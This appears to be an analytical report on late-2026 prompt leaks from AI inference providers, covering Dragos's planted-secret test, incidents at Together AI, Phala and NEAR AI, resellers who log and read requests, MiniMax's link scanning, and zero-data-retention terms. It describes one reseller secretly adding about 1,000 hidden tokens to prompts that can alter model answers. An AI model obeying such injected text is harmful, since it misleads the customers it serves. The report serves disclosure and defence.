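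The shared rented server suggests that one attacker broke into two of the three providers, so the three break-ins may be the work of only two attackers. On 1 November this attacker also began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing whether systems can be broken into, but only to confirm that keys they already had still worked. Nothing here suggests that an AI system carried out the original break-ins. Some of the AWS logs contained the names of ARTEX and Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers. KBY Technologies reports that such names appeared in only a small fraction of the traffic, so a search for them would miss most of what this attacker did.

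### Why the ZDR flag did not protect stolen requests

In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests had the ZDR flag. Both providers may still have kept their promises, because ZDR limits only what a provider keeps after processing. An intruder can copy a prompt before then, either on the server running the model or on the gateway that receives requests.

An intruder might also find the prompts in a log or database, and then it matters whether the provider should have stored them.

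| Where the intruder gets the text | Can the intruder get flagged prompts? | Did the provider break its ZDR promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving at the gateway | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Memory of the server running the model | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A log that leaves out flagged prompts | No | No |
| A log that includes flagged prompts | Yes | Yes, unless an exception in the policy allowed the log |

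Both kinds of theft occur in practice. According to Cornelißen, Together AI has acknowledged that someone downloaded stored prompt samples, and Phala has described an intruder who could read requests during processing.

In the largest case, the theft of rejected requests suggests that requests were copied on arrival, though KBY Technologies rightly calls this an interpretation and not a confirmed cause. This is the best evidence of copying in transit, but nobody has reported stolen ZDR requests at that provider. Those reports concern the two others.

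The only hint about those others comes from KBY Technologies, which reports that the attacker who had secrets from two providers used them together "almost immediately". That fits somebody reading requests live, but an attacker checking a log every few minutes would look much the same from outside.

Comparing theft rates for flagged and unflagged prompts would help show how the secrets are being stolen. Suppose researchers send a provider 500 prompts with the flag and 500 without it, mixed together over the same days. If a thief uses secrets from 200 unflagged prompts and no flagged ones, the thief is probably reading a log, and the provider has kept flagged prompts out of it. If the thief uses secrets from about 200 of each, either the thief is copying requests in transit or the provider is storing flagged prompts too.

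Investigators need to know when the intruder got in to separate those two explanations. For example, someone who broke in on 10 October cannot have copied a request in transit on 1 October. If the intruder has a secret from that request, and the secret had gone to no other company, the provider must have stored it. Dragos can compare theft rates from its own records, but it would normally need the provider's help to date the break-in.

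*Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a post on the German blog blog.bubam.de, concludes that Dragos showed the ZDR promise failing in several places. That is fair if it means that customers who relied on the label still lost data. But the break-ins are not enough evidence that several providers secretly stored prompts. The better evidence of disregarded privacy settings comes from the Chinese laboratory whose systems opened planted links.

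ZDR can still make a break-in much less damaging. Suppose an intruder has full access to a provider for one hour. If the provider stores nothing, the intruder gets that hour's prompts. If it keeps prompts for 30 days, the intruder may also be able to take those from the previous 720 hours. ZDR helps most when an intrusion is short, and less when an intruder stays for months and can collect prompts as they arrive.

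### Sellers who switched on request logging

On the reseller marketplace, the people reading customers' prompts were the sellers chosen to answer them. Sellers offer to serve a model at a certain price, and the marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller, whose server receives the full text. Request logging is an ordinary feature of server software, useful for finding faults and checking bills. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* quotes Moore's description of the sellers' method, which was to list a model at the lowest price, "enable request logging, and wait."

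Choosing sellers on price alone favours those who read prompts. In an invented example, running a model costs $0.30 per million tokens and a typical request has 5,000 tokens, so each request costs the seller $0.0015. If one request in 10,000 contains a key that the seller can sell for $20, each request also brings in $0.002 on average. The seller could then give the answers away and still make money, and an honest seller could not match that price for long.

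Stolen access can also lower prices. Cornelißen reports Dragos's warning that part of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, describes similar findings by the identity-management company Okta, which studied the wider black market for AI access. Okta saw discounts of 70 to 90% and found nearly 900 active users of one service, "Poison Claude", that apparently paid for Anthropic's models with promotional AWS credits. A key stolen from one customer's prompt could in principle be used to provide the cheap model access that attracts the next customer. Neither Okta nor Dragos has shown that the people behind the three break-ins supply this marketplace.

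The sellers Dragos caught appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. They opened planted links in a browser and guessed at login pages by hand. One person, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in over SSH as "root", the user with full control of a machine. Criminals sometimes route their traffic through strangers' home connections, so the address alone is weak evidence of where this person was. But the hand-typed login attempts make it very unlikely that this was an automatic scanner.

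The same Mac was also used to test several planted AWS keys, including one that Dragos had not intended for the marketplace. Dragos had sent that key through a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. A reseller could therefore have read prompts from customers of that router who were trying to avoid resellers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

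Sellers can change prompts as well as read them. Dragos found one who adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A 100-token question becomes about 1,100 tokens long, which may cost more if the customer pays by the token. Hidden text can also contain instructions that alter the model's answers.

Whether logging requests breaks a retention promise depends on the seller's terms. A seller that never offered ZDR may be free to keep a log for debugging, but no terms would justify trying the passwords in it.

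*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that Dragos did not name the marketplace or say that it belongs to OpenRouter. The reseller finding is not evidence that OpenRouter lets private individuals bid for its customers' requests, though the marketplace is easy to confuse with OpenRouter, which can also choose providers by price.

### Large US providers that fetched links again

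Dragos also saw large US providers revisit planted links after a request, including the one that was still opening a link more than two months after a single search request.

The most ordinary explanation is a web crawler, a program that visits pages so that a search service can index them. Crawlers keep lists of known addresses and return to them to look for changes. If the search endpoint added the planted link to such a list, repeat visits would follow automatically, without anyone reading the prompt. Other explanations are possible:

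- A security scanner may recheck old links, because a harmless page can later turn malicious.
- Engineers may rerun saved requests to test a new version of their software, and the new version opens the links again.
- The provider may have passed the link to a system that collects web pages for training models.

The explanations differ in how much the provider must have kept. A crawler or scanner needs only the link, while rerunning a request requires the whole prompt. If the provider's known crawler visited the link regularly and nobody used the prompt's other secrets, that would suggest the provider had indexed the link.

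Even the harmless version can expose private documents. Many services let users share a document through a long secret link that works for anyone who has it. If a search service indexes the page, it might show the document to strangers. The customer may not be covered by a retention promise, because a provider can handle searches under different terms from its model requests.

### What the findings mean for customers' prompts

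Providers handled Dragos's bait alongside real requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the real requests too. This is a reasonable inference, because an intruder would have had to recognise the bait to copy only that, and an intruder who recognised it would have had good reason to leave it alone.

But the intruder may not have kept everything. Every Dragos prompt contained secrets, so the test can't show what happened to prompts without any. AWS keys have a recognisable format, so a thief could search passing traffic for them and save only the matches, and Dragos would still have lost every key in the October windows. Customers who pasted in a database password at the time should assume that someone has it, while those who asked for help with a cover letter are less certain to have lost anything but also less likely to find out, because reading a cover letter doesn't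 trigger an alert.

The test also doesn't measure what share of all AI traffic leaked. A couple of hundred stolen keys out of two million prompts is about 1 in 10,000, but that rate depends on which routes Dragos chose as much as on the providers' security. If a leaking provider received 1% of the test prompts and 10% of customers' traffic, the test would understate the exposure tenfold, and if the percentages were reversed, the test would overstate it tenfold.

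Even a tiny share of traffic can include many prompts. Suppose a provider with 1% of OpenRouter's August traffic of 10 trillion tokens a day leaked everything for three hours in 100 days. It would have leaked 12.5 billion tokens, or 2.5 million requests of 5,000 tokens each, which is 1 in 80,000 of the tokens OpenRouter would have handled over those 100 days.

The breached providers would have to publish how long the intruders had access, and how many requests arrived in that time, before real figures could replace these invented ones. OpenRouter could count the requests it sent to each affected endpoint, but customers also reach these providers directly and through other routers. Only the marketplace's operator could supply a comparable count for the marketplace, and that count would not show which sellers had logging switched on.

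## What Together AI and Phala reported about their own incidents

Two of the providers whose notices OpenRouter links to, Together AI and Phala, have published accounts of how customers' prompts leaked. Together AI is a US company that hosts open models, and Phala is a smaller provider that sells private access to models on protected hardware. Dragos could see that someone had used a planted secret, but only the companies could search their own servers for the cause. Outsiders can't easily check the companies' findings, and both companies have an interest in keeping their customers.

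### Together AI's stored prompt samples

Together AI published its notice on 21 November 2026, two days after the Dragos report. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes the incident as involving a subset of the prompts that customers sent to its serverless inference service in June and July. ("Serverless" means that customers pay per request and share Together's machines.) Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, relays the company's account of what happened:

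1. While testing its software, Together collected samples of prompts from requests to three models: MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Customers had sent most of these requests on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July.
2. Together stored the samples in a private repository on Hugging Face.
3. An AI coding agent was helping to develop *xorl*, a repository of code that Together publishes on GitHub. The agent committed a credential to it, meaning that it saved the credential in the public repository's history. The credential opened the private repository.
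4. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

The outsider then tried to use secrets found in the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. The researchers were presumably from Dragos, since OpenRouter lists Together's notice in its response to the Dragos report.

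Two of Together's earlier decisions mattered at least as much as the coding agent's mistake of committing the credential, which a tired programmer could also have made. Together kept real prompts that contained working secrets, and it left a credential for those prompts within reach of an agent that was writing public code. If Together had tested its software with invented prompts, the same mistake would have exposed nothing of value.

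Together says it collected the samples "with authorization". This could mean that customers agreed to let Together store their prompts for testing, or that a manager at Together approved the collection without customers knowing.

In its one-line summary of the incident, Together mentions a subset of prompts but doesn't say whether any were covered by a ZDR promise. If the samples included any ZDR requests, Together broke the definition that OpenRouter was using in June, which ruled out storage for any period. A provider might argue that the November wording, "no routine storage", allows a one-off test sample, but that would be hard to defend here because Faisal describes the testing as routine. If Together left ZDR requests out of the samples, it kept its retention promise but still lost other customers' prompts.

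### When the samples were exposed

The four dates are when customers sent the requests, and the theft came later. The stolen prompts include some from 14 July, and Together disclosed the theft on 21 November, so the outsider downloaded them at some point in those 130 days. Faisal writes that the credential was exposed long enough for the attacker to take all the samples before Together reverted the commit.

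After a commit is reverted, anyone can still read the credential in the repository's history, because Git, the system that GitHub is built on, undoes a change by adding a new one. The credential keeps working until its owner cancels it, so a customer trying to work out the period of risk needs the date when Together cancelled it, which may be earlier or later than the date of the revert.

The risk to the customer lasts even longer, because a thief can use a stolen password until the customer changes it, whether or not Together has deleted the samples. Someone who sent a database password on 24 June and heard about the theft on 21 November had no reason to change it for 150 days.

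Dragos may be able to narrow the 130 days, because its records should show when it sent each of the five decoys and when somebody first tried one. If the first attempt came on 20 July, for example, the outsider must have had at least that secret within six days of the last main sampling date.

The five decoys could also help estimate what share of customers' prompts Together had sampled. Suppose Dragos sent 200 prompts to the three models through Together on the July dates, and the five decoys came from five different prompts. Together would then have sampled about 2.5% of requests, though with so few hits the true share could be between about 1% and 6%. The estimate would be lower if several decoys came from the same prompt, which is possible because Dragos put more than one secret in each prompt.

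### How Together's account fits the Dragos findings

Together's notice can't explain the late October theft, the largest Dragos found, because Together describes five decoys in stored samples from the summer.

Together's report might describe one of the other two break-ins. Dragos dates the earliest of the three to mid-July, close to Together's last main sampling date. But many companies could have had a problem in mid-July, and Dragos has not named Together as one of the three.

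Together says it saved prompts on particular days in July, and that an outsider later took them all from another company's servers without needing access to the machines that ran the models. Dragos would have seen secrets leak from a few prompts sent on those days, while prompts from the days in between set off no alarm. If Together's account is right, that pattern would have misleadingly suggested an intruder who repeatedly broke in and copied live requests.

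The same explanation is much less likely for the October theft. Someone tried some of those keys within hours, and a sample collected for testing software would probably not include the requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Still, an investigator who sees thefts grouped by date should check whether the provider was sampling requests on those dates before concluding that an intruder took them.

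### Phala's server in developer mode

Phala published a preliminary report, which OpenRouter links to, and a detailed one later in November. Phala's business depends on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the server's operator. According to Cornelißen, Phala described an intruder who could read requests while Phala's systems were processing them, which TEEs are meant to prevent.

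Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how this was possible. Miller, who has reviewed systems of this kind as a volunteer, writes that the attack depended on two failures:

- The attacker broke into systems outside the TEE's protection, specifically Phala's monitoring dashboard. Companies use such dashboards to watch the load and errors on their servers.
- The server that the attacker reached was running in a developer bypass mode, a setting for development work that leaves out the protection.

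According to this account, Phala was not using the hardware's protection on that server, so the hardware itself did not fail. Customers' prompts sent there had no more protection than they would have had on ordinary hardware.

This explanation is convenient for Phala, because a flaw in the hardware would threaten everything it sells, while a wrong setting on a server can be fixed quickly. But the explanation has some support from outside the company. Miller reports that Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously described similar problems in which Phala's production traffic passed through software left in development bypass mode.

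Those warnings also make Phala's position more awkward. If Phala is one of the three providers that learned of a break-in only from Dragos, it may really not have known about the intruder, but the warnings had already described the kind of weakness that let the intruder read prompts.

Phala's notice concerns November. The company also had a separate incident on 1 June, when, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), an attacker used a bug in its cloud service to change other people's virtual machines. Phala wrote that it had fixed the bug, undone every unauthorised change and emailed the affected customers. Dragos sent its first test prompts in July, so they could not have detected the June attack.

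### How much traffic Phala handled

Miller reports that most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter. Public figures show that OpenRouter sent Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day over the month that ended on 11 November. If requests averaged 5,000 tokens, that is 8 to 15 million requests a day, or roughly 330,000 to 625,000 an hour. The number the intruder could have read was probably lower, because reading them all would have required access to everything Phala processed for OpenRouter, and Miller refers to a single breached server.

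Phala nevertheless handled only 0.16% to 0.3% of OpenRouter's tokens, based on Miller's figure of around 25 trillion a day for OpenRouter as a whole.

OpenRouter's traffic to Phala stopped after 11 November, eight days before Dragos published its report and eleven days before OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers. The simplest explanation is that OpenRouter already knew about the problem and cut Phala off, although Phala could also have taken its own service offline to investigate.

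Citing a post on X, Miller says the three dropped providers were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. The end of Phala's traffic is consistent with that list. But OpenRouter had not named the three by 1 December, and one post is weak evidence that Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud were dropped. Being dropped also does not show that a provider was breached.

Phala's description resembles what Dragos inferred about the October theft, in which an intruder seemed to copy requests as they arrived. The traffic also ended about two weeks after that theft. Phala is therefore a plausible candidate, but an intruder with live access to any other provider would have left the same signs, and Dragos has not named Phala either.

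### What outsiders can check

A company's report on its own break-in can provide information that planted secrets can't. It can give the cause, as Together did with the leaked credential, and cover customers whose prompts contained no bait. It can also list the dates and models that customers should look for in their own records. Somebody who never used GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 or MiniMax M3 through Together, for example, can probably disregard that incident.

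Outsiders can test parts of such a report. The public history of *xorl* may still show when the agent committed the credential, unless Together has rewritten the history to remove it. Dragos can compare the dates of its five decoys with the sampling dates. But nobody outside Together can inspect the private repository to count the prompts or see whether any came from ZDR requests.

An incident at a third company, NEAR AI, shows how much more outsiders can do when a provider publishes its configuration. NEAR AI also sells protected inference, but it is not among the companies whose notices OpenRouter lists. In its *Security Incident Report* (2026), dated 9 November, NEAR AI reported that an intruder had exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models, and had taken control of one server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests on that server,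 including those in confidential mode.

Miller went through NEAR AI's public files and found that its configuration had never set the administrator's password meant to protect the SGLang function the attacker used. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, let outside requests reach the function. Miller also dates the attack to 6–8 November. NEAR AI accurately described a vulnerability in SGLang, but that description alone would lead a reader to blame SGLang too much. A similar review might show that Together's and Phala's accounts need similar qualification.

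NEAR AI wrote that it had found "no indication" that anyone had accessed stored conversations from its Private Chat product. The weight of such a statement depends on the company's logs. Finding nothing is good evidence that no one opened the conversations if the company records every file that someone opens and the intruder could not alter those records. A company that keeps few records would find nothing even if someone had opened the conversations.

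Zero data retention makes it harder to tell customers what was stolen. Together had stored the samples, so it could in principle go through them and tell each customer which prompts the outsider took. A provider that deletes prompts after processing can work out when the intruder had access and, from its metadata, which customers sent requests during that time. But it has no copy of the prompts, so it can't tell those customers which of their secrets were in the text, and they have to treat everything they sent in that period as exposed. Customers are still better off, because deleted prompts can't be stolen later, but an honest ZDR provider may publish a vaguer notice than one that kept everything.

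### Affected providers that published nothing

Together and Phala published these accounts voluntarily. OpenRouter was encouraging all affected providers to write up their incidents, but the others had posted nothing by 22 November. The other notice on OpenRouter's list, from Novita, concerns MiniMax requests, as does one that Atlas Cloud published separately.

OpenRouter could warn only its own customers. Anyone who bought access directly from one of the silent providers, or through another router, depends on that provider or router to notify them.

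Unreported incidents also distort comparisons between providers. Together now appears in headlines about leaked prompts, while a provider that had a worse break-in and didn't disclose it would not. A customer who leaves Together for a competitor because it has never reported an incident may be choosing a company that had one and didn't disclose it, or one that hasn't checked for incidents.

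## What happened to requests sent to MiniMax models

Systems at MiniMax, a Chinese AI laboratory, opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. For prompts that Dragos had marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. The visits usually came two or three days after the request. OpenRouter's customers could reach MiniMax's models through MiniMax itself or through other providers.

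Visits on this scale mean that something was processing prompts in bulk, whereas a single visit would be ambiguous. They also mean that marking a prompt as private did not exclude its links from this processing.

Oddly, marked prompts led to visits more often than unmarked ones. For example, if half of the prompts were marked and the overall visit rate was 55%, the rate for unmarked prompts would have been about 43%. Visits occurred only when a prompt reached MiniMax's own cloud, so the most likely explanation is that marked prompts were routed there more often. Nothing published suggests that MiniMax singled out private prompts.

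### How MiniMax came to be named

OpenRouter's email of 21 November named MiniMax, which Moore had not done in the Dragos report. Developers posted the email's full text on the discussion site Hacker News. Novita named MiniMax in the title of its own notice the day after OpenRouter's email.

Reuters published its report on 26 November, with Moore as its source. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) links to that report and credits Reuters with revealing that MiniMax was the company in the Dragos investigation, but the name had already been public for five days when Reuters published. Reuters added details of where the visits came from, which Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026) retells most fully.

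These articles and the one in The News International all repeat Reuters, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm its report. The News International also overstates what happened when it writes that MiniMax "admitted the data breach". MiniMax admitted that its own system had opened links, but did not report a break-in.

Apple removed MiniMax's companion app Talkie from its App Store on 25 November, citing sexual content. Some coverage combines the removal with the OpenRouter story, but Le Monde Informatique found no technical connection between them.

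### OpenRouter's email to customers

OpenRouter emailed paying customers to warn that third parties may have read their MiniMax prompts and outputs. According to 송, each email listed how many requests the account had sent to these models, which providers had handled them, and over what period, so customers could find the requests in their own records. 송 also passes on advice to replace keys.

OpenRouter based the warning on links planted between July and October, which someone or something had opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests finished. It gave two other results that help to locate the problem:

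- The same test with other models at the same providers produced no visits, with one exception.
- Nobody had used the AWS keys planted in the MiniMax prompts.

The first result suggests that the source was MiniMax rather than a general leak at the resellers. The second is mildly reassuring, because a criminal reading complete MiniMax prompts would probably have tried some of the keys in them, as the thief did in late October. But somebody could also have read the prompts without trying the keys.

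OpenRouter's email warned customers about both prompts and outputs, which went beyond this evidence. The test showed that links had leaked, but not that anyone had read whole prompts, and it showed even less about outputs. The warning was still justified, because OpenRouter could not see what MiniMax had stored.

OpenRouter also told customers that the problem lay with MiniMax and the companies forwarding to it, not with OpenRouter. The test results support this account of the leak itself, but OpenRouter had labeled these endpoints ZDR, and customers had relied on that label.

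### How requests to other providers reached MiniMax

OpenRouter named three providers in the email: Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake. All three had told OpenRouter that they passed requests for MiniMax models on to MiniMax. With Novita as the example, such a request would ordinarily travel like this:

1. The customer turns on the ZDR flag. OpenRouter sees that Novita's endpoint has a ZDR label and sends the prompt there.
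2. Novita sends the prompt on to MiniMax's public service, using Novita's own account.
3. MiniMax runs the model. It treats Novita as the customer and applies whatever privacy settings Novita's account has.
4. The answer returns through Novita and OpenRouter.

The customer's flag affects only the first step. MiniMax learns about it only if Novita passes it on or arranges equivalent terms for its own account.

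MiniMax's account to StreamLake fits this explanation. According to the email, MiniMax said that content moderation had been on at its endpoint before 22 October and that it had since enabled ZDR. Dragos saw the collection of links stop on 22 October. The matching dates suggest that a setting on MiniMax's side probably controlled the collection and was probably wrong for private requests during most of the test.

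The delayed visits followed prompts sent to MiniMax's cloud. Reuters reported that they did not occur when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines, so the model files themselves do not appear to have sent any data.

### What Novita and Atlas Cloud told their customers

| | Novita | Atlas Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Why requests went to MiniMax | A routing configuration sent them there instead of keeping them on Novita's infrastructure | It used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid processing in China |
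| What may be affected | Requests for MiniMax models from 28 May to 11 November | Requests to M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash |
| Warning | Third parties may have accessed or stored the requests | Treat every secret sent to these models as exposed, and revoke it |

Novita's dates come from Radar Digital and cover 168 days, a long time for a routing error to go unnoticed. MiniMax would normally have charged Novita for every forwarded request, so the forwarding should have appeared on Novita's bills. It is unclear whether Novita's engineers knew about it.

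The period starts more than a month before Dragos sent its first prompts, so the test cannot show whether MiniMax's systems were already opening links in June. It ends 20 days after link collection stopped. Novita was right to include those last days, because its customers' prompts were still going to a company they had not chosen. OpenRouter's traffic to Phala also ended after 11 November, so a warning from Dragos or OpenRouter may have reached Novita and Phala at about that time.

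Atlas Cloud chose to forward requests to MiniMax, and seems to have thought that a data centre in Singapore would address its customers' concerns about China. A server's location doesn't determine who operates it or who can read its logs. Atlas Cloud has since stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax.

The Chinese edition of the anoni.net article dates Atlas Cloud's notice to 24 November, although other coverage mentioned a notice a day earlier. Atlas Cloud's notice is the more useful of the two warnings because it names the models and tells customers to search both prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links. Novita's warning gives dates that customers can compare with their billing records.

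Atlas Cloud said its own findings were consistent with MiniMax's explanation. This is limited support, because a reseller can see that it forwarded a prompt but not what MiniMax did with it. Atlas Cloud also tells customers to replace any database password that was in the same prompt as a link. The password would be safe if MiniMax stored only links, as its account implies, but replacing it is sensible while nobody outside MiniMax can check.

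### MiniMax's explanation

In its notice of 24 November, *Update on URL Access in Forwarded API Requests*, MiniMax wrote that a system monitoring for security threats had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. The affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as ZDR.

MiniMax said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, not full conversations. It had switched off the system on the forwarding paths it had confirmed, and had deleted the recorded links. In the requests it checked, it found no disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties apart from the visits to the links.

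Prompts sent to a reseller might still be going through the monitoring system if MiniMax has not yet confirmed that the reseller forwards them. The phrase "the requests it checked" could mean most requests or a small sample.

The notice also doesn't make clear whether requests from customers with their own MiniMax accounts were affected. OpenRouter found the same pattern whether it sent requests to MiniMax directly or through a reseller. MiniMax may count both as forwarded, since OpenRouter is an intermediary. But if a security system was scanning links for threats, MiniMax would have had just as much reason to use it on requests that nobody had forwarded.

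MiniMax's explanation had also changed. It had told StreamLake about content moderation (checking whether text breaks rules), but now described monitoring for security threats. 송 relays a Startup Fortune report that MiniMax had attributed its retention of prompts to the content rules of China's internet regulator. If the report is accurate, MiniMax kept prompts as well as links, and the notice is wrong or incomplete. But the report is several steps removed from MiniMax, so the notice is better evidence of what the company claims. MiniMax could also have run content moderation and security monitoring at the same time.

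### Whether automatic scanning explains the delay

Startup Fortune argued that a live filter would have opened the links immediately, so a delay of days suggested that someone had later opened stored text. The links were indeed stored for at least 40 hours, and MiniMax now agrees that it stored them. But a program could also have opened them after a delay, by working through a stored list on a schedule.

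For example, suppose MiniMax closes a list of new links twice a week, at alternating intervals of 72 and 96 hours, and a scanner opens the links 40 hours after each list closes. The delay would range from 40 hours for a link that arrives just before a list closes to almost 136 hours for one that just misses a list and waits through the longer interval. That is close to the reported range of 40 to 130 hours. A daily list with the same 40-hour wait would produce delays of only 40 to 64 hours.

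The times of the visits would show much more than the range does. Take two links, one sent on Monday at 09:00 and one on Tuesday at 09:00:

| What opens the links | Monday's link | Tuesday's link |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled batch | Thursday 03:00 | Thursday 03:00 |
| A queue with a fixed 60-hour wait | Wednesday 21:00 | Thursday 21:00 |
| People working through a list | Wednesday 14:10 | Friday 10:35 |

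Dragos has the time of every visit to its servers, so it could check for these patterns without MiniMax's help. The wide range of delays already makes the fixed wait unlikely. Large groups of links opened within minutes of each other, at the same hours each week, would strongly support MiniMax's account.

A scan two days after a request cannot protect the model or the customer during that request. It could help MiniMax build a list of dangerous sites or find accounts that send malicious links. Those are ordinary security tasks, but they benefit MiniMax more than the customer who asked it not to keep any data.

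### Who opened the links

The repeated visits came from an internet connection in Singapore, where MiniMax has data centres. Given this and MiniMax's admission, the company's own scanner is the obvious explanation for most of the visits. Three other observations need separate explanations.

The complete link appeared in a workplace chat after Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters. Reuters identified the chat platform as Feishu, which belongs to ByteDance, and reported that devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link. The most innocent explanation is that staff investigating the complaint searched a log for the eight characters, found the full link and pasted it into a chat. Even then, staff as well as the scanner would have had access to the log, and could have searched it for links from private prompts 24 days after the request.

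Somebody also tried to download the private code repositories that Dragos mentioned in prompts to MiniMax. These attempts came after the link collection stopped on 22 October, and iMagazine reports that they came from a different cloud. A program gathering code or a person who wanted the code might try to copy a repository, but a program that checks web pages for threats normally would not. If the prompts dated from before 22 October, somebody still had the repository addresses after MiniMax enabled ZDR. Компьютерное Обозрение notes that nobody knows who made the attempts.

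The evidence from Russia is much weaker. Researchers saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the planted links, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them. That traffic is not enough to infer a Russian buyer or intruder.

MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or the download attempts. Its statement that it found no disclosure to third parties may be true if the chat belonged to its own staff and the downloader was one of its own systems. If either belonged to someone else, at least some links reached a third party, which MiniMax has not acknowledged.

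### Whether storing a link breaks a ZDR promise

A link in a prompt is part of the prompt, and may be the most sensitive part if it opens a private document. Logging links does not meet OpenRouter's strict June definition of ZDR. It does not meet the looser November wording either, because automatically logging links from many requests is routine storage.

Some exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) are reasonable, but customers have to know about them beforehand. OpenAI tells customers in *our commitment to zero data retention* that it will keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even in ZDR deployments. MiniMax could argue that security logging also deserves an exception, but customers learned about its link log only after Dragos had caught it.

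Opening the links is a separate problem that a retention promise doesn't clearly cover. Visiting a private link can download a document the customer never put in the prompt. It can also use up a link that works only once, such as a password reset link. Both could happen even if MiniMax deleted every link immediately after visiting it.

It is less clear whose promise failed. OpenRouter's list of 1 May labelled MiniMax "No training" but not ZDR, so MiniMax may not have promised ZDR for the resellers' accounts before October. MiniMax's published customer terms were much looser. In March, *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) found a clause saying that using confidential information for "improving algorithms or enhancing services" did not breach confidentiality. A reseller may have negotiated stricter terms, but if it had not, it was promising its customers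 something that MiniMax had never promised.

In that case, the reseller is mostly to blame for the false label, and MiniMax is responsible for not telling the people whose links it opened. If MiniMax had promised a reseller ZDR and its monitoring system ignored the setting, MiniMax is mostly at fault. The contracts between MiniMax and the three resellers would show whether it made that promise, but none of the companies has published them.

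### Records that would settle the dispute

Dragos knows when each visit reached its servers and which address it came from. MiniMax should know when its scanner ran and which links it opened. If every visit from Singapore matches an entry in the scanner's log, those visits were automatic. Any visit without a matching entry needs another explanation.

Other records would test the claim that MiniMax stored only links:

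- the settings of the monitoring system, including older versions, to show which parts of a request it copied;
- samples or backups of the security log from before the deletion;
- the log's access history, to show which staff searched it and whether anyone exported data;
- the resellers' forwarding records, to show which requests reached MiniMax and under which account settings.

By 22 November, neither OpenRouter nor MiniMax had published full logs, and MiniMax's notice on 24 November gave conclusions rather than full logs. MiniMax also decided to delete the links it had recorded, which makes a later check harder. Deletion protects customers from further use of those links and was better than leaving them in an ordinary log. But unless MiniMax first gave a sealed copy to an outside investigator, it may have destroyed the best record of whose links it had opened.

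## What contracts, audits and hardware checks can show about retention

OpenRouter labeled endpoints ZDR because their providers had published or agreed to a policy of not storing prompts. For stronger assurance, customers can look for a detailed contract, an independent auditor's report, or a processor that lets them verify which software it is running. None of these would have exposed every failure found in November.

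### ZDR terms at OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic

A contract establishes what a provider owes the customer and gives the customer a legal claim if the provider breaks it. It does not show what the provider's servers do. It may also cover less than the customer expects, because companies attach different conditions to zero data retention.

| | OpenAI | Mistral | Anthropic's most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
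| How a customer gets ZDR | OpenAI must approve it | The customer gives a reason, and Mistral may refuse | Only by a temporary exception for eligible organisations |
| What ZDR leaves out | Stored files, batches, saved conversations and other functions | Files, batches, agents, the chat product and preview models | Not applicable by default |
| What the company may still keep | Images flagged as possible child abuse material, and some other flagged content from customers it has warned | Data in the excluded products | All prompts and answers for 30 days, and longer in some cases |

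The exclusions are easy to miss because they depend on which function a program uses. OpenAI lists 28 functions and marks 13 of them as eligible for ZDR. If a customer with ZDR pastes a document into a chat request, OpenAI keeps no ordinary log of it, but if the customer first uploads the document to OpenAI's file store, OpenAI can keep it until the customer deletes it. Mistral also distinguishes between requests it can answer without retaining data and products that need stored data to work.

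OpenAI also treats some short-term storage as compatible with ZDR. It may keep the model's intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours, in encrypted form, on the machine that processed the prompt.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models with a minimum retention period of 30 days, including Claude Fable 5.2. The rule applies wherever a company offers these models, so a customer can't avoid it by going through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule exists because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works.

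Anthropic has lost some business because of this. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many companies declined to use Fable 5, and that the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. These customers could make an informed choice, unlike Novita's customers who turned on the ZDR flag and didn't know that MiniMax was receiving their prompts.

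### The New York Times court order

A 2025 court order showed how not storing data differs from promising to delete it later. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, the court required the company to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations and API content (requests from customers' programs) indefinitely, including material it would normally have deleted within 30 days.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had not stored their prompts. Suppose two companies, one with ZDR and one without, sent the same prompt on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would have had to keep the prompt from the company without ZDR past its deletion date in July, but would have had no copy of the other company's prompt to keep.

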